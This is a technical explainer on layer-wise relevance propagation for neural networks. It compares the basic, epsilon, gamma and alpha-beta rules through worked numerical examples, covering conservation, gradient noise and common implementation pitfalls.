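# The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules of layer-wise relevance propagation

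## What does relevance propagation compute, and why does its basic rule need stabilising?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. Given a photograph and the score that a network assigned to the class "castle", LRP divides the score among the pixels to show which parts of the picture raised it and which lowered it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) introduced the method, and several versions are now in use. They all work backwards from the network's output to its input, but they differ in the rule by which each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons below it. The simplest rule, LRP-0, becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules are three ways to fix this.

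### A heatmap for one prediction

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete from the age of the mix and the amounts of seven ingredients. For one mix, the network predicts low strength. An explanation of that prediction consists of eight signed numbers, one per input. The small amount of cement and the young age of the mix account for the low prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. Researchers call such explanations local because each mix has its own eight numbers.

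An image has too many inputs to list the relevance score of each one. VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier used in much of the LRP literature, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers instead draw the scores over the image as a heatmap, usually with red for positive and blue for negative.

A linear model multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the products, so the natural relevance score for input i is w_i x_i. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the weight alone is not enough, because it is the same for every example, whether or not the feature is present. They also want the sign to show whether an input counts for or against the class. If a classifier separates urban scenes from all others, buildings and cars should receive positive scores and trees negative ones.

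LRP treats a deep network one layer at a time because the network as a whole has no single list of products to read off.

### Contributions, pre-activations and the starting score

Take a neuron k and the neurons j in the layer below it, whose outputs, or activations, are a_j. Neuron k multiplies each activation by a weight w_jk. The product z_jk = a_j w_jk is the contribution of j to k. The sum of all the contributions plus a constant b_k, the bias, is the pre-activation:

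z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k

The neuron then applies an activation function. Most work on LRP concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a_k = max(0, z_k). A neuron whose output is zero is called inactive.

Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. Without a bias, z_k = P − N, and the neuron is active only if P is larger than N. Two neurons can have the same pre-activation but very different P and N, and most of the differences between the LRP rules are in how they treat these two quantities.

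The backward pass of LRP starts from one number, the classifier's score for a class before the softmax function that usually turns the scores into probabilities. A probability would be a worse starting point because it also changes when the scores of other classes change. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, runs VGG-16 on a photograph of a castle and gets 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 9.4 for "monastery". He keeps the 11.0 and sets the scores of the other 999 classes to zero. In his finished heatmap, which combines several rules, the outline of the castle is red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue because they lowered the castle score. To see what in the picture supports "church", one could start from the 9.5 instead.

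### The basic rule

Relevance, written R, is the share of the explained score that a neuron or an input receives. The output neuron starts with all of it. Under LRP-0, which some papers call LRP-z, each neuron k then splits its relevance R_k among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions. A lower neuron usually feeds many upper ones, and its relevance is the sum of what they all send it:

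R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) R_k

Montavon's tutorial implements this in four steps. The first computes z_k for every upper neuron, and the second divides R_k by z_k to give a ratio s_k. The third adds up the weighted ratios for every lower neuron, c_j = Σ_k w_jk s_k, and the fourth multiplies that sum by the neuron's activation, R_j = a_j c_j. The explanation takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass through the network.

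Now a neuron to try it on, which will serve for all the rules. Neuron A has three inputs, each with activation 1, and no bias. The contributions are +4, +1 and −2, so P = 5, N = 2 and the pre-activation is 3. Suppose the layers above have given it a relevance of 3 to share. The ratio R_k / z_k is 3/3 = 1, and the three inputs receive +4, +1 and −2. Positive relevance goes to the inputs that pushed the neuron up and negative relevance to the one that held it down. (Negative relevance means evidence against the score being explained. An input that played no part receives zero.)

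The three scores add up to 3, the amount that came in. This property, called conservation, means that the relevance a layer passes down sums to the relevance it received. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws, by which the current entering a junction in an electrical circuit equals the current leaving it. If conservation holds at every layer, the pixel scores of the castle picture sum to 11.0, and a reader can treat each score as part of the network's output.

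Biases spoil this a little. The bias belongs to the pre-activation, so it takes a share of the relevance, but there is no neuron below to which that share could go. Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the inputs as

R_k (1 − b_k / z_k)

If neuron A has a bias of +1, its pre-activation rises to 4. The inputs then receive +3, +0.75 and −1.5, which sum to 2.25, and the remaining 0.75 goes to the bias. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation is 2 and the inputs receive +6, +1.5 and −3, which sum to 4.5, more than the neuron's relevance of 3. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the missing or surplus relevance over the inputs if exact conservation matters.

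Many different ways of sharing relevance satisfy the conservation law, and some of them make poor explanations. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that shares relevance by the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. For neuron A, this rule would assign the inputs about 1.71, 0.43 and 0.86. These sum to 3, so relevance is conserved, but the third input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the neuron's output.

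### What happens when contributions nearly cancel

Neuron B also has three inputs with activation 1, no bias and a relevance of 3 to redistribute. Its contributions are +4, +1 and −4.9. Only the last differs from neuron A's, but it makes N almost equal to P, so the pre-activation z_k is only 0.1. LRP-0 therefore multiplies every contribution by R_k / z_k = 30.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
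| Contributions | +4, +1, −2 | +4, +1, −4.9 |
| P | 5 | 5 |
| N | 2 | 4.9 |
| Pre-activation P − N | 3 | 0.1 |
| Relevance to share | 3 | 3 |
| LRP-0 scores | +4, +1, −2 | +120, +30, −147 |
| Sum of the scores | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons conserve relevance, but neuron B receives 3 units and passes down relevances whose absolute values sum to 297. The inputs below B will therefore appear on the heatmap in strong red and blue, as the most important in the neighbourhood, even though B is barely active.

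The scores are also sensitive to small changes in the contributions. If the third contribution were −4.95 and the relevance still 3, the scores would double to +240, +60 and −297. At −4.99 they would be +1,200, +300 and −1,497. More generally, Bach and colleagues note that the relevance a neuron passes down can take unbounded values when its pre-activation is small.

Under LRP-0, a neuron with a small activation can still receive a large relevance. Its share is proportional to its contribution to the layer above, which is its activation times a weight, and the weight can be large. If neurons A and B have activations of 3 and 0.1 and feed an output neuron without a bias through weights of 1 and 30, each contributes 3. The output is then 6, and each receives a relevance of 3. A weight of 30 is extreme for one connection, but in a deep network many paths lead from a neuron to the output. Several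 moderate weights in a row, or many paths whose contributions have the same sign, have the same effect.

### Why the basic rule amounts to gradient × input

If neurons A and B in the small network share the same three inputs, LRP-0 gives the first input a total relevance of 4 + 120 = 124, the second 1 + 30 = 31 and the third −2 − 147 = −149. These totals are also the derivatives of the output with respect to the three inputs. For example, a small increase in the first input raises the output by 4 times that increase through A and by 30 × 4 = 120 times that increase through B.

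Gradient × input is an older and simpler explanation method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. It follows from the chain rule that applying LRP-0 to every layer of any ReLU network without biases produces exactly the same scores.

Write f for the output score. The claim is that every neuron k has the relevance

R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

At the output this is true at once, since the relevance there is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it is true for some layer. An active ReLU neuron has a_k = z_k, so dividing its relevance by its pre-activation leaves the bare derivative: R_k / z_k = ∂f/∂a_k. An inactive neuron has no activation and no relevance, and passes nothing down. Put this into the LRP-0 formula for the layer below:

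R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k, with the sum over the active neurons k

That sum is ∂f/∂a_j by the chain rule, because a small change in a_j changes each active neuron k by w_jk times as much and leaves inactive neurons unchanged. The claim therefore also holds for the layer below, and for every earlier layer down to the input, where it becomes R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

(Biases do not disturb the derivation as long as the denominator z_k includes them. What they disturb is conservation: the input scores then sum to the output minus whatever the biases contributed.)

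Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that using LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network is identical to gradient × input, and that using the epsilon rule throughout with a small constant comes close to it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the epsilon version of this equivalence, for ReLU networks without biases, among the known reductions of one explanation method to another.

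Neuron B's ratio of 30 is therefore the derivative of the output with respect to B's activation, rather than an accident of dividing by a small number. If every layer above uses LRP-0, B's relevance shrinks in step with its pre-activation and the ratio stays at 30. The scores are large because the output is sensitive to B, but they stay bounded. This depends on the rules used in the layers above, which can differ from layer to layer. Some rules give a nearly inactive neuron a share of relevance that does not shrink with its activation, and dividing by the small pre-activation can then produce unbounded scores, as Bach and colleagues warn.

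### Shattered gradients

If LRP-0 follows the gradient, its heatmaps can be no steadier than the gradient. In the network with neurons A and B, raising the third input from 1 to 1.02 lowers B's pre-activation to 0.002. The output is then 3.02, and the input scores are 124, 31 and about −152. Raising the third input to 1.03 switches B off. The output barely changes, to 2.94, but the scores become 4, 1 and −2.06, each at least 30 times smaller in magnitude than before.

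The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. According to the 2020 review, the number of these jumps grows exponentially with depth in the worst case.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the effect in deliberately simple networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and knowing the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

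Their theory explains this by counting paths. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each and a quarter are active for both. So the second input activates only half of the neurons that the first does, and this halving repeats at every layer. The correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers up to the output, and is about one in a thousand after ten layers. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the correlation falls only as 1/√L if the network also uses batch normalisation (which rescales the activations) and a suitable scaling of the layers.

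Balduzzi and colleagues studied why very deep networks are hard to train. Their analysis applies to networks before training, and they expect shattering to lessen as training proceeds, so the factor of 1/2^L does not measure the noise in a trained classifier's heatmaps. Some evidence suggests that the noise survives training, though. In the 2020 review, a trained VGG-16 scores consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster from frame to frame than the score itself does.

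The LRP heatmaps support this. Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave VGG-16 a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a cat and applied LRP-0 in every layer, once for each animal. Both maps were densely speckled and hard to tell apart, even though they were supposed to explain different classes. The same authors report that LRP-0 works well on shallower networks, such as the small digit classifier LeNet-5, as one would expect if depth causes the problem.

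Shattering may not be the only cause of the noise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) look at maps of the plain gradient. They observe that researchers have offered several hypotheses for the noise but few rigorous analyses, and they add their own hypothesis, which involves irrelevant features. For LRP, the exact mixture of causes matters less than it might, because any noise in the gradient passes unchanged into the LRP-0 scores.

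### The three repairs

Bach and colleagues recognised the problem with small pre-activations in their 2015 paper and proposed two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from coming too close to zero. The alpha-beta rule divides the positive contributions by their own sum and the negative contributions by theirs, so the small difference between the two sums never appears in a denominator. Early applications used one rule for the whole network.

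The gamma rule came four years later. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, credit it to a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and colleagues. The rule keeps the single fraction of LRP-0 but enlarges every positive weight before computing that fraction. For a neuron like B, this moves the denominator away from zero.

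## What does the epsilon term absorb?

The epsilon rule keeps the contributions of LRP-0 and changes only the number that divides them:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The user chooses a positive constant ε. Bach and colleagues define the rule so that ε is added to the denominator when the pre-activation z_k is positive or zero and subtracted when it is negative. This always moves the denominator away from zero, so its absolute value is at least ε. An input with contribution z_jk therefore receives at most |z_jk| · |R_k| / ε from neuron k, even when the contributions to k nearly cancel.

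### One factor for the whole neuron

Suppose z_k is positive. The new share of input j is its LRP-0 share times a second fraction:

z_jk / (z_k + ε) = (z_jk / z_k) · (z_k / (z_k + ε))

The second fraction does not depend on j, so it is the same for every input of the neuron. LRP-ε takes the neuron's LRP-0 scores and multiplies them all by this damping factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The rest of the neuron's relevance, a fraction

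ε / (z_k + ε)

reaches no input. The ε term absorbs it. A neuron whose pre-activation equals ε loses half its relevance. If the pre-activation is nine times ε, the neuron loses a tenth, and if it is a ninth of ε, the neuron loses nine tenths. (For a negative z_k the same formulas hold with its absolute value.)

With a bias b_k and a positive pre-activation, the formula that Bach and colleagues give for the amount reaching the inputs becomes

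R_k (1 − (b_k + ε) / (z_k + ε))

ε absorbs relevance as an additional bias would, although it played no part in the prediction. As ε becomes very large, the fraction of relevance it absorbs approaches 1, leaving almost none for the inputs.

Here are neurons A and B again, each with a relevance of 3 to share, and with ε = 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +4, +1, −2 | +4, +1, −4.9 |
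| Pre-activation | 3 | 0.1 |
| LRP-0 scores | +4, +1, −2 | +120, +30, −147 |
| Damping factor | 3/4 | 1/11 |
| LRP-ε scores | +3, +0.75, −1.5 | +10.9, +2.7, −13.4 |
| Sum of the scores | 2.25 | 0.27 |
| Relevance absorbed | 0.75 | 2.73 |

Neuron B loses about 91 per cent of its relevance to the epsilon term, and A loses only 25 per cent. The term also makes the scores of B's inputs much steadier. When B's third contribution moves from −4.9 to −4.99, the first input's score rises from 10.9 to 11.9. Without the term, it would rise from 120 to 1,200.

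B still has the larger scores. Their absolute values add up to 27, against 5.25 for A. As long as the two neurons receive equal relevance, B's total is larger at every ε, because its positive and negative contributions are both larger than A's and its denominator is smaller.

Epsilon also reduces the jumps that make LRP-0 maps erratic. In the small network with neurons A and B, the first input's LRP-0 score fell from 124 to 4 when B switched off. If the output neuron still uses LRP-0 but A and B use ε = 1, the same step lowers the score only from 3.23 to 2.98. The change is smaller because B's damping factor shrinks towards zero as B nears the point where it switches off, so B has almost no influence on the map when it reaches that point.

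### Weak evidence and cancelling evidence

A pre-activation can be small because large contributions cancel, as in neuron B, or because the contributions themselves are small. For example, neuron C has contributions of +0.08, +0.04 and −0.02, so its pre-activation is also 0.1. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, accordingly describe ε as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

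Both neurons have a damping factor of 1/11 because the factor depends only on the net input. The epsilon rule therefore damps C as much as B, the neuron that caused the problem. With a relevance of 3, LRP-0 gives C's inputs scores of +2.4, +1.2 and −0.6, which are unremarkable because their contributions mostly have the same sign. Epsilon reduces them to about +0.22, +0.11 and −0.05.

Epsilon also shrinks positive and negative scores in the same proportion. A's positive scores add up to 2.5 times its negative ones under both LRP-0 and ε = 1, while B's positive and negative totals are almost equal in size in both cases. If B dominates a region of the heatmap, a larger ε makes the mixture of red and blue there fainter but no redder.

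The balance between positive and negative relevance can shift when several neurons pass relevance to the same input, because each neuron has its own damping factor. In the shared network, setting ε = 1 for both neurons changes the LRP-0 totals of 124, 31 and −149 to about 13.9, 3.5 and −14.9. The excess of positive over negative relevance grows from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent because A, whose evidence is mostly positive, keeps more of its relevance.

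### Why a large epsilon gives sparse maps

When ε is well above most pre-activations in a layer, only the few neurons with a strong net input pass on much relevance. Pixels that affect the output mainly through the other neurons get scores near zero and appear white on the heatmap. Samek and colleagues call this a sparsification effect. They say the rule dissipates relevance by design, to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, and they have found that it works well in fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional layers.

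The losses compound from layer to layer. A neuron whose pre-activation is four times ε keeps 80 per cent of its relevance, but only about 11 per cent survives along a path through ten such neurons. If the pixel scores for "castle" sum to 1.2 instead of the network's output of 11.0, a reader can still rank the pixels but can no longer treat each score as a part of that output. The absorbed fraction also differs between images, so a pixel with twice the score of a pixel in another image did not necessarily matter twice as much.

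A heatmap alone may not reveal how much relevance ε has absorbed. To draw heatmaps for an older type of image classifier, Bach and colleagues divide each pixel's score by the largest absolute score in the picture. This makes a map that retains a tenth of the output as bright as one that retains all of it. When ε is large, it helps to print the sum of the scores next to the output so that readers can see the loss.

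Some of the relevance that ε absorbs may reflect real evidence. Suppose an output of 10 comes half from one neuron with an activation of 5 and half from a hundred neurons with activations of 0.05 each, all with weights of 1. LRP-0 gives each half a relevance of 5. If the layer below uses ε = 1, the single neuron passes on about 4.2 of its 5 units, and the hundred weak neurons together pass on about 0.24 of their 5. In the resulting map, the network would appear to rely almost entirely on one feature. Filtering with ε is based on the assumption that weak neurons carry mostly noise, which fails when a network spreads its evidence across many weak neurons.

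### A guard or a filter

People use the same formula for two purposes. The first is to keep a program from dividing by zero. Montavon's tutorial adds 0.000000001 to every denominator, including those of layers that otherwise use plain LRP-0. For neuron B, whose pre-activation is 0.1, this absorbs one part in a hundred million of the relevance, and the scores stay at +120, +30 and −147. The added term matters only when a pre-activation is zero or within rounding error of zero.

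The second purpose of ε is to filter, and for this it has to be comparable to the pre-activations of the neurons it is meant to suppress. At ε = 0.01, neuron B still keeps 91 per cent of its relevance and gives its first input a score of 109. If a paper reports "LRP-ε" without the value of ε, its relevance map could therefore be very close to gradient × input or heavily filtered.

The value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the layer. Multiplying all the weights and any biases into one layer of a ReLU network by 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10, changes neither the function the network computes nor the LRP-0 explanation. But that layer's pre-activations become ten times larger, so ε = 1 absorbs 50 per cent of B's relevance instead of 91, and about 3 per cent of A's instead of 25.

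The tutorial's code, last revised in 2019, avoids this by setting ε to a fraction of the root mean square of a layer's own pre-activations, which measures their typical size regardless of sign. The fraction is 0.1 for one layer of a small digit classifier and 0.25 for the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16. If A and B made up a whole layer, the root mean square would be about 2.12 and the VGG-16 setting would give ε = 0.53. A would then keep 85 per cent of its relevance and B 16 per cent. Rescaling the layer would change ε in proportion and leave these percentages unchanged.

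The tutorial explains twelve digits at once, and its code computes ε from an average over all twelve as well as over the neurons. The map for one digit therefore depends slightly on which others are in the batch. Computing a separate ε for each example would prevent this. The user still has to choose the factors 0.1 and 0.25, but a factor is easier to reuse across networks than an absolute value.

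### What goes wrong without the sign

Many formulas and programs, including the tutorial's, add ε without the sign function. This makes no difference for positive pre-activations. For negative ones, adding ε moves the denominator towards zero. With ε = 1 and a pre-activation of −0.9, the unsigned denominator is 0.1 and the signed one is −1.9. The unsigned rule's scores are therefore 19 times as large as the signed rule's and have the opposite sign. At a pre-activation of exactly −1, the unsigned rule divides by zero, which ε was supposed to prevent.

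In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, the mistake is usually harmless. A neuron with a negative pre-activation is inactive and has no relevance to redistribute, so the size of the denominator hardly matters unless it is exactly zero. Montavon's digit classifier also has a ReLU at the output, so the same reasoning applies there, and the added ReLU changes nothing when explaining positive scores. The sign matters for neurons that can be active with a negative pre-activation, such as those with hyperbolic tangent activations, which Bach and colleagues included in their original formulation. It also matters for an output that predicts a quantity rather than a class.

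(Programmers who do use the sign function face a smaller trap. Numerical libraries usually define the sign of zero as zero, which would remove the stabiliser from exactly the neurons that need it most. The definition by Bach and colleagues avoids this by counting zero as positive.)

### A recent case: forecasting a chaotic system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, applied the epsilon rule to a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos. The network has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and predicts the system's three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead, with an R² of 0.9999 on test data. They used ε = 0.1 in every layer. They call this value relatively large and say that it damps neurons with small pre-activations and gives a smoother redistribution.

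They had rescaled each variable to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation at the output. The hidden layers have no such fixed scale. Their printed formula always adds a positive ε, although forecasts in these units are often negative. Taken literally, it would divide by zero for a forecast of −0.1.

One comparison of explanation methods used the scores of every input for every output at 500 points. The LRP-ε scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, or 0.90 ignoring signs. Using the gamma rule in the penultimate layer gave the same correlations. Using a version of the alpha-beta rule that ignores negative contributions in the same layer lowered them to 0.68 and 0.50.

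Because the true equations of the Lorenz system are known, Higgs and colleagues could also build a physical counterpart to gradient × input, using the system's derivatives instead of the network's. Excluding the weakest quarter of influences, LRP-ε matched this counterpart on the direction of an input's influence at least 90 per cent of the time. The correlation in magnitude was at least 0.86.

At this setting, epsilon cleaned up the gradient-based explanation but did not fundamentally change it. How far this applies to image classifiers is uncertain, because a network with three hidden layers has little gradient noise for a filter to remove. A correlation over all the scores also depends mostly on the large ones, which tend to come from strongly active neurons, and epsilon damps those least.

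### Removing the division altogether

The user still has to choose ε, and Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose a rule that has no such constant. Relative LRP, or R-LRP, does not divide by the pre-activation. In a fully connected layer whose neurons each have M inputs, it multiplies every contribution by the relevance of the neuron above and divides by M:

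R_j = (1 / M) Σ_k z_jk R_k

Neurons A and B each have three inputs and a relevance of 3. A passes down +4, +1 and −2, and B passes down +4, +1 and −4.9. No small denominator inflates B's scores, but they sum to only 0.1, so B passes on about 3% of the relevance it received, while A passes on all of it. Nyiri and Gibaru say that their rule satisfies conservation up to a multiplicative factor. That factor depends on the pre-activations along the way, so the size of a score does not show how much of the output it accounts for.

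When ε is far larger than every pre-activation, LRP-ε divides all contributions by practically the same number, ε. In a fully connected ReLU network, R-LRP therefore gives the same map as LRP-ε with a very large ε, apart from a constant factor. R-LRP removes the need to choose ε by, in effect, making it very large.

Nyiri and Gibaru test it by keeping only the inputs with the highest scores, blacking out the rest and running the network on what remains. On handwritten digits, all the methods they compare soon pass 95 per cent accuracy. The difference is larger for a network that classifies cats and dogs, built on the convolutional layers of VGG-16. With 15 per cent of the inputs left, R-LRP reaches an accuracy of 0.81, while the best of the other rules reaches 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On images from 1,000 classes, LRP-ε does worst, with about 2.5 per cent accuracy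 when a quarter of the pixels remain.

These results are weaker evidence about epsilon as a filter than they seem. Nyiri and Gibaru list ε values of 0.01 and 0.001, with no adjustment for the scale of each layer. Unless the pre-activations are very small, an ε of this size only keeps the denominator away from zero, and the poor result is roughly what one would expect from gradient × input in a deep network. A fairer comparison would have used an ε scaled to the root mean square of the pre-activations, as in the tutorial.

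On ResNet50, a deeper network with skip connections, repeated division by small values made the LRP-ε scores overflow. Nyiri and Gibaru could prevent this only with an ε above 1, which gave poor maps, and they left the rule out of that comparison. R-LRP also has a problem on ResNet50, because relevance from a block's convolutions and from its skip connection can end up on different scales, and adding the two produces visible artefacts. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each part by the ratio of its sums at the two ends of the block. Positive and negative scores can again cancel in the sum used as the denominator, and they acknowledge that skip connections are an exception to their claim of avoiding division by small values.

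## How does alpha-beta separate positive from negative evidence?

Unlike the epsilon rule, the alpha-beta rule (LRP-αβ) lets the user set the proportion of positive to negative relevance that a neuron passes down. It divides the positive contributions to neuron k by their own sum P_k and the negative ones by theirs, N_k. Two constants, α and β, fix how much relevance goes to each side:

R_j = Σ_k (α · z⁺_jk / P_k − β · z⁻_jk / N_k) R_k

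Here z⁺_jk is z_jk when the contribution z_jk is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻_jk is the absolute value of z_jk when z_jk is negative and zero otherwise. Neither denominator contains the difference P − N.

A neuron's positive fractions add up to 1, and so do its negative ones. The positive contributions therefore receive α R_k in total and the negative ones −β R_k, for a sum of (α − β) R_k. Relevance is conserved if α − β = 1. This leaves one free parameter, β ≥ 0, and the two usual settings are α = 1 with β = 0 (α1β0) and α = 2 with β = 1 (α2β1). Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend α2β1 because it gives sharp heatmaps on many kinds of network and its negative scores show the evidence against a class.

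Neurons A and B receive a relevance of 3 each, as before:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +4, +1, −2 | +4, +1, −4.9 |
| LRP-0 scores | +4, +1, −2 | +120, +30, −147 |
| α1β0 scores | +2.4, +0.6, 0 | +2.4, +0.6, 0 |
| α2β1 scores | +4.8, +1.2, −3 | +4.8, +1.2, −3 |

Both neurons get the same alpha-beta scores because their positive contributions are identical and each has a single negative contribution, which receives the whole negative share whether it is −2 or −4.9. Changing B's third contribution to −4.99 multiplied the LRP-0 scores by ten, but it leaves the alpha-beta scores unchanged. The drawback of this stability is that the scores no longer reflect how nearly the positive and negative contributions cancelled.

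### How much negative evidence α2β1 shows

The α2β1 rule keeps negative evidence and can amplify it. It assigns A's third input a relevance of −3, compared with −2 under LRP-0.

LRP-0 gives the negative side of a neuron −N / (P − N) times the neuron's relevance. LRP-0 is therefore the alpha-beta rule with a β that varies from neuron to neuron, 2/3 for A and 49 for B. α2β1 fixes β at 1, which agrees with LRP-0 only if N is exactly half of P. Compared with LRP-0, α2β1 enlarges the negative evidence when N is less than half of P, as in A, and shrinks it when N is more than half, as in B.

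A version between the two appears in experiments by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They choose β separately for each neuron, so that negative and positive relevance stand in the same proportion as N and P, but never let it exceed 3. Solving their condition gives β = N / (P − N), so below the cap the rule is simply LRP-0. A would keep its scores of +4, +1 and −2, and B, at the cap, would get +9.6, +2.4 and −9. (The solution they print has P + N in the denominator. This looks like a sign slip, since β could then never reach the cap.)

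Biases still receive a share of the relevance. Bach and colleagues count a positive bias as part of P and a negative one as part of N. If A has a bias of +1, P rises to 6, and α2β1 gives the inputs +4, +1 and −3 and the bias +1. With a bias of −1, the inputs receive +4.8, +1.2 and −2, which sum to 4 instead of 3 because the bias receives −1. Under α1β0, a negative bias has no effect on how a neuron divides its relevance.

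### Two conventions for the sign of β

The sign of β varies between papers, so it helps to check a paper's formula before copying its settings. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so the rule called α2β1 here has α = 2 and β = −1 in their notation. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) follows the same convention, whereas Samek and colleagues switched to a minus sign and α − β = 1 in their 2016 paper.

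A positive β has a different meaning when the rule adds the β term instead of subtracting it. Bach and colleagues illustrate their conservation law with α = β = 1/2, which would give A's inputs scores of +1.2, +0.3 and +1.5. The input that lowered the neuron's activation would then get the largest positive score. This setting conserves relevance, but it has the same fault as the rule they reject elsewhere in the paper for ignoring the signs of contributions.

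Mixing the conventions is easy to detect. If a program uses the convention α + β = 1 and the user enters α = 2 and β = 1, neuron A passes down +4.8, +1.2 and +3. These sum to 9, three times the relevance A received, and the total triples again at every layer below.

### One-sided neurons

The derivation of conservation assumed that each neuron has both positive and negative contributions. Suppose neuron D has only two contributions, +4 and +1, and a relevance of 3. Because neither is negative, no input receives the negative share. α2β1 therefore assigns the inputs +4.8 and +1.2, which total 6, twice D's relevance. Ten consecutive layers of such neurons would multiply the relevance by 1,024.

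A program may not report an error when N is zero. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives the alpha-beta rule from a two-player game on the network, common implementations add a small ε to both denominators. The negative term is then zero divided by ε, which is zero, so the program doubles the relevance without warning. This happens at every neuron of an average-pooling layer that follows a ReLU, because the layer's inputs are never negative and averaging uses only positive weights. The simplest correction is to use α = 1 and β = 0 for any neuron whose N is zero.

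That restores conservation, but the scores still jump when the last contribution on one side reaches zero. If D has a third contribution of −0.001, LRP-0 assigns that input a relevance of −0.0006, which seems reasonable for something so weak. α2β1 assigns it −3, because the negative side receives the same total however small it is. As the contribution shrinks, its score stays at −3, then drops to zero when the contribution does. At that point, the correction also reduces the other two scores from +4.8 and +1.2 to +2.4 and +0.6. The alpha-beta rule therefore removes the instability that arises when the two sides nearly cancel, but introduces another when the total on one side is close to zero.

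Data and networks with many exact zeros are the most prone to this problem. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained networks on graphs, one to predict who catches a disease from whom and one to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water. They report that the alpha-beta rule with β different from zero was quite unstable when inputs or weights contained zeros. Zeros were frequent in their inputs because they encoded each category as a row of zeros with a single one, and frequent in their weights because a penalty on absolute size drove many weights to zero. They used an epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁶ instead. They give no measurements of the instability and do not say whether one-sided neurons caused it, though zeros make such neurons more common. For the disease problem, they also encoded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so that relevance could reach a feature whose value was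 "no".

### Negative outputs

Suppose a network gives a class a score of −3, from contributions of +1 and −4. LRP-0 starts with a relevance of −3, divides by the pre-activation, which is also −3, and returns +1 and −4. The alpha-beta rule doesn't divide by the pre-activation, so the negative sign of the starting relevance doesn't cancel, and the input that raised the score gets negative relevance. α1β0 returns −3 and 0, and α2β1 returns −6 and +3.

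Under α1β0 every fraction in every layer is non-negative, so a negative starting score makes the whole heatmap negative. Hidden ReLU neurons cannot cause this because their activations are never negative. But a hyperbolic tangent neuron can have a pre-activation of −3 and still raise the output through a negative weight above it. Its relevance is then positive, and α1β0 gives all of it to the contributions that raised the pre-activation and so lowered the output. Swapping the two shares whenever the pre-activation is negative corrects the signs in both cases.

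### α1β0 as a random walk

Setting β to zero avoids the jump that occurs when the negative side is nearly empty. Samek and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that, when activations are non-negative, the resulting α1β0 rule is the same as both the z⁺ rule of deep Taylor decomposition, a theory of relevance propagation, and excitation backpropagation, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016.

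Excitation backpropagation treats the fractions z⁺_jk / P_k as probabilities. A random walk starts at the output neuron for the class and moves down one layer at a time until it reaches the input. At each step, the probability of moving to a neuron is proportional to that neuron's positive contribution to the current one. In a network without biases, the α1β0 score of a pixel is the class score times the probability that the walk ends at that pixel.

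If every layer uses α1β0, no pixel can get a score of the opposite sign to the output being explained. In Montavon's heatmap for "castle", a traffic sign that lowered the class score is blue, which could not happen under this rule. Relevance also then spreads like a random walk that starts at the class the user wants to explain. Where a long random walk ends often hardly depends on where it began, so the heatmap may hardly depend on the chosen class.

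### Why maps for different classes look alike

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied α1β0 to VGG-16 on a picture of a cat and a dog. The map for the "Persian cat" score was practically the same as the map for the "King Charles spaniel" score.

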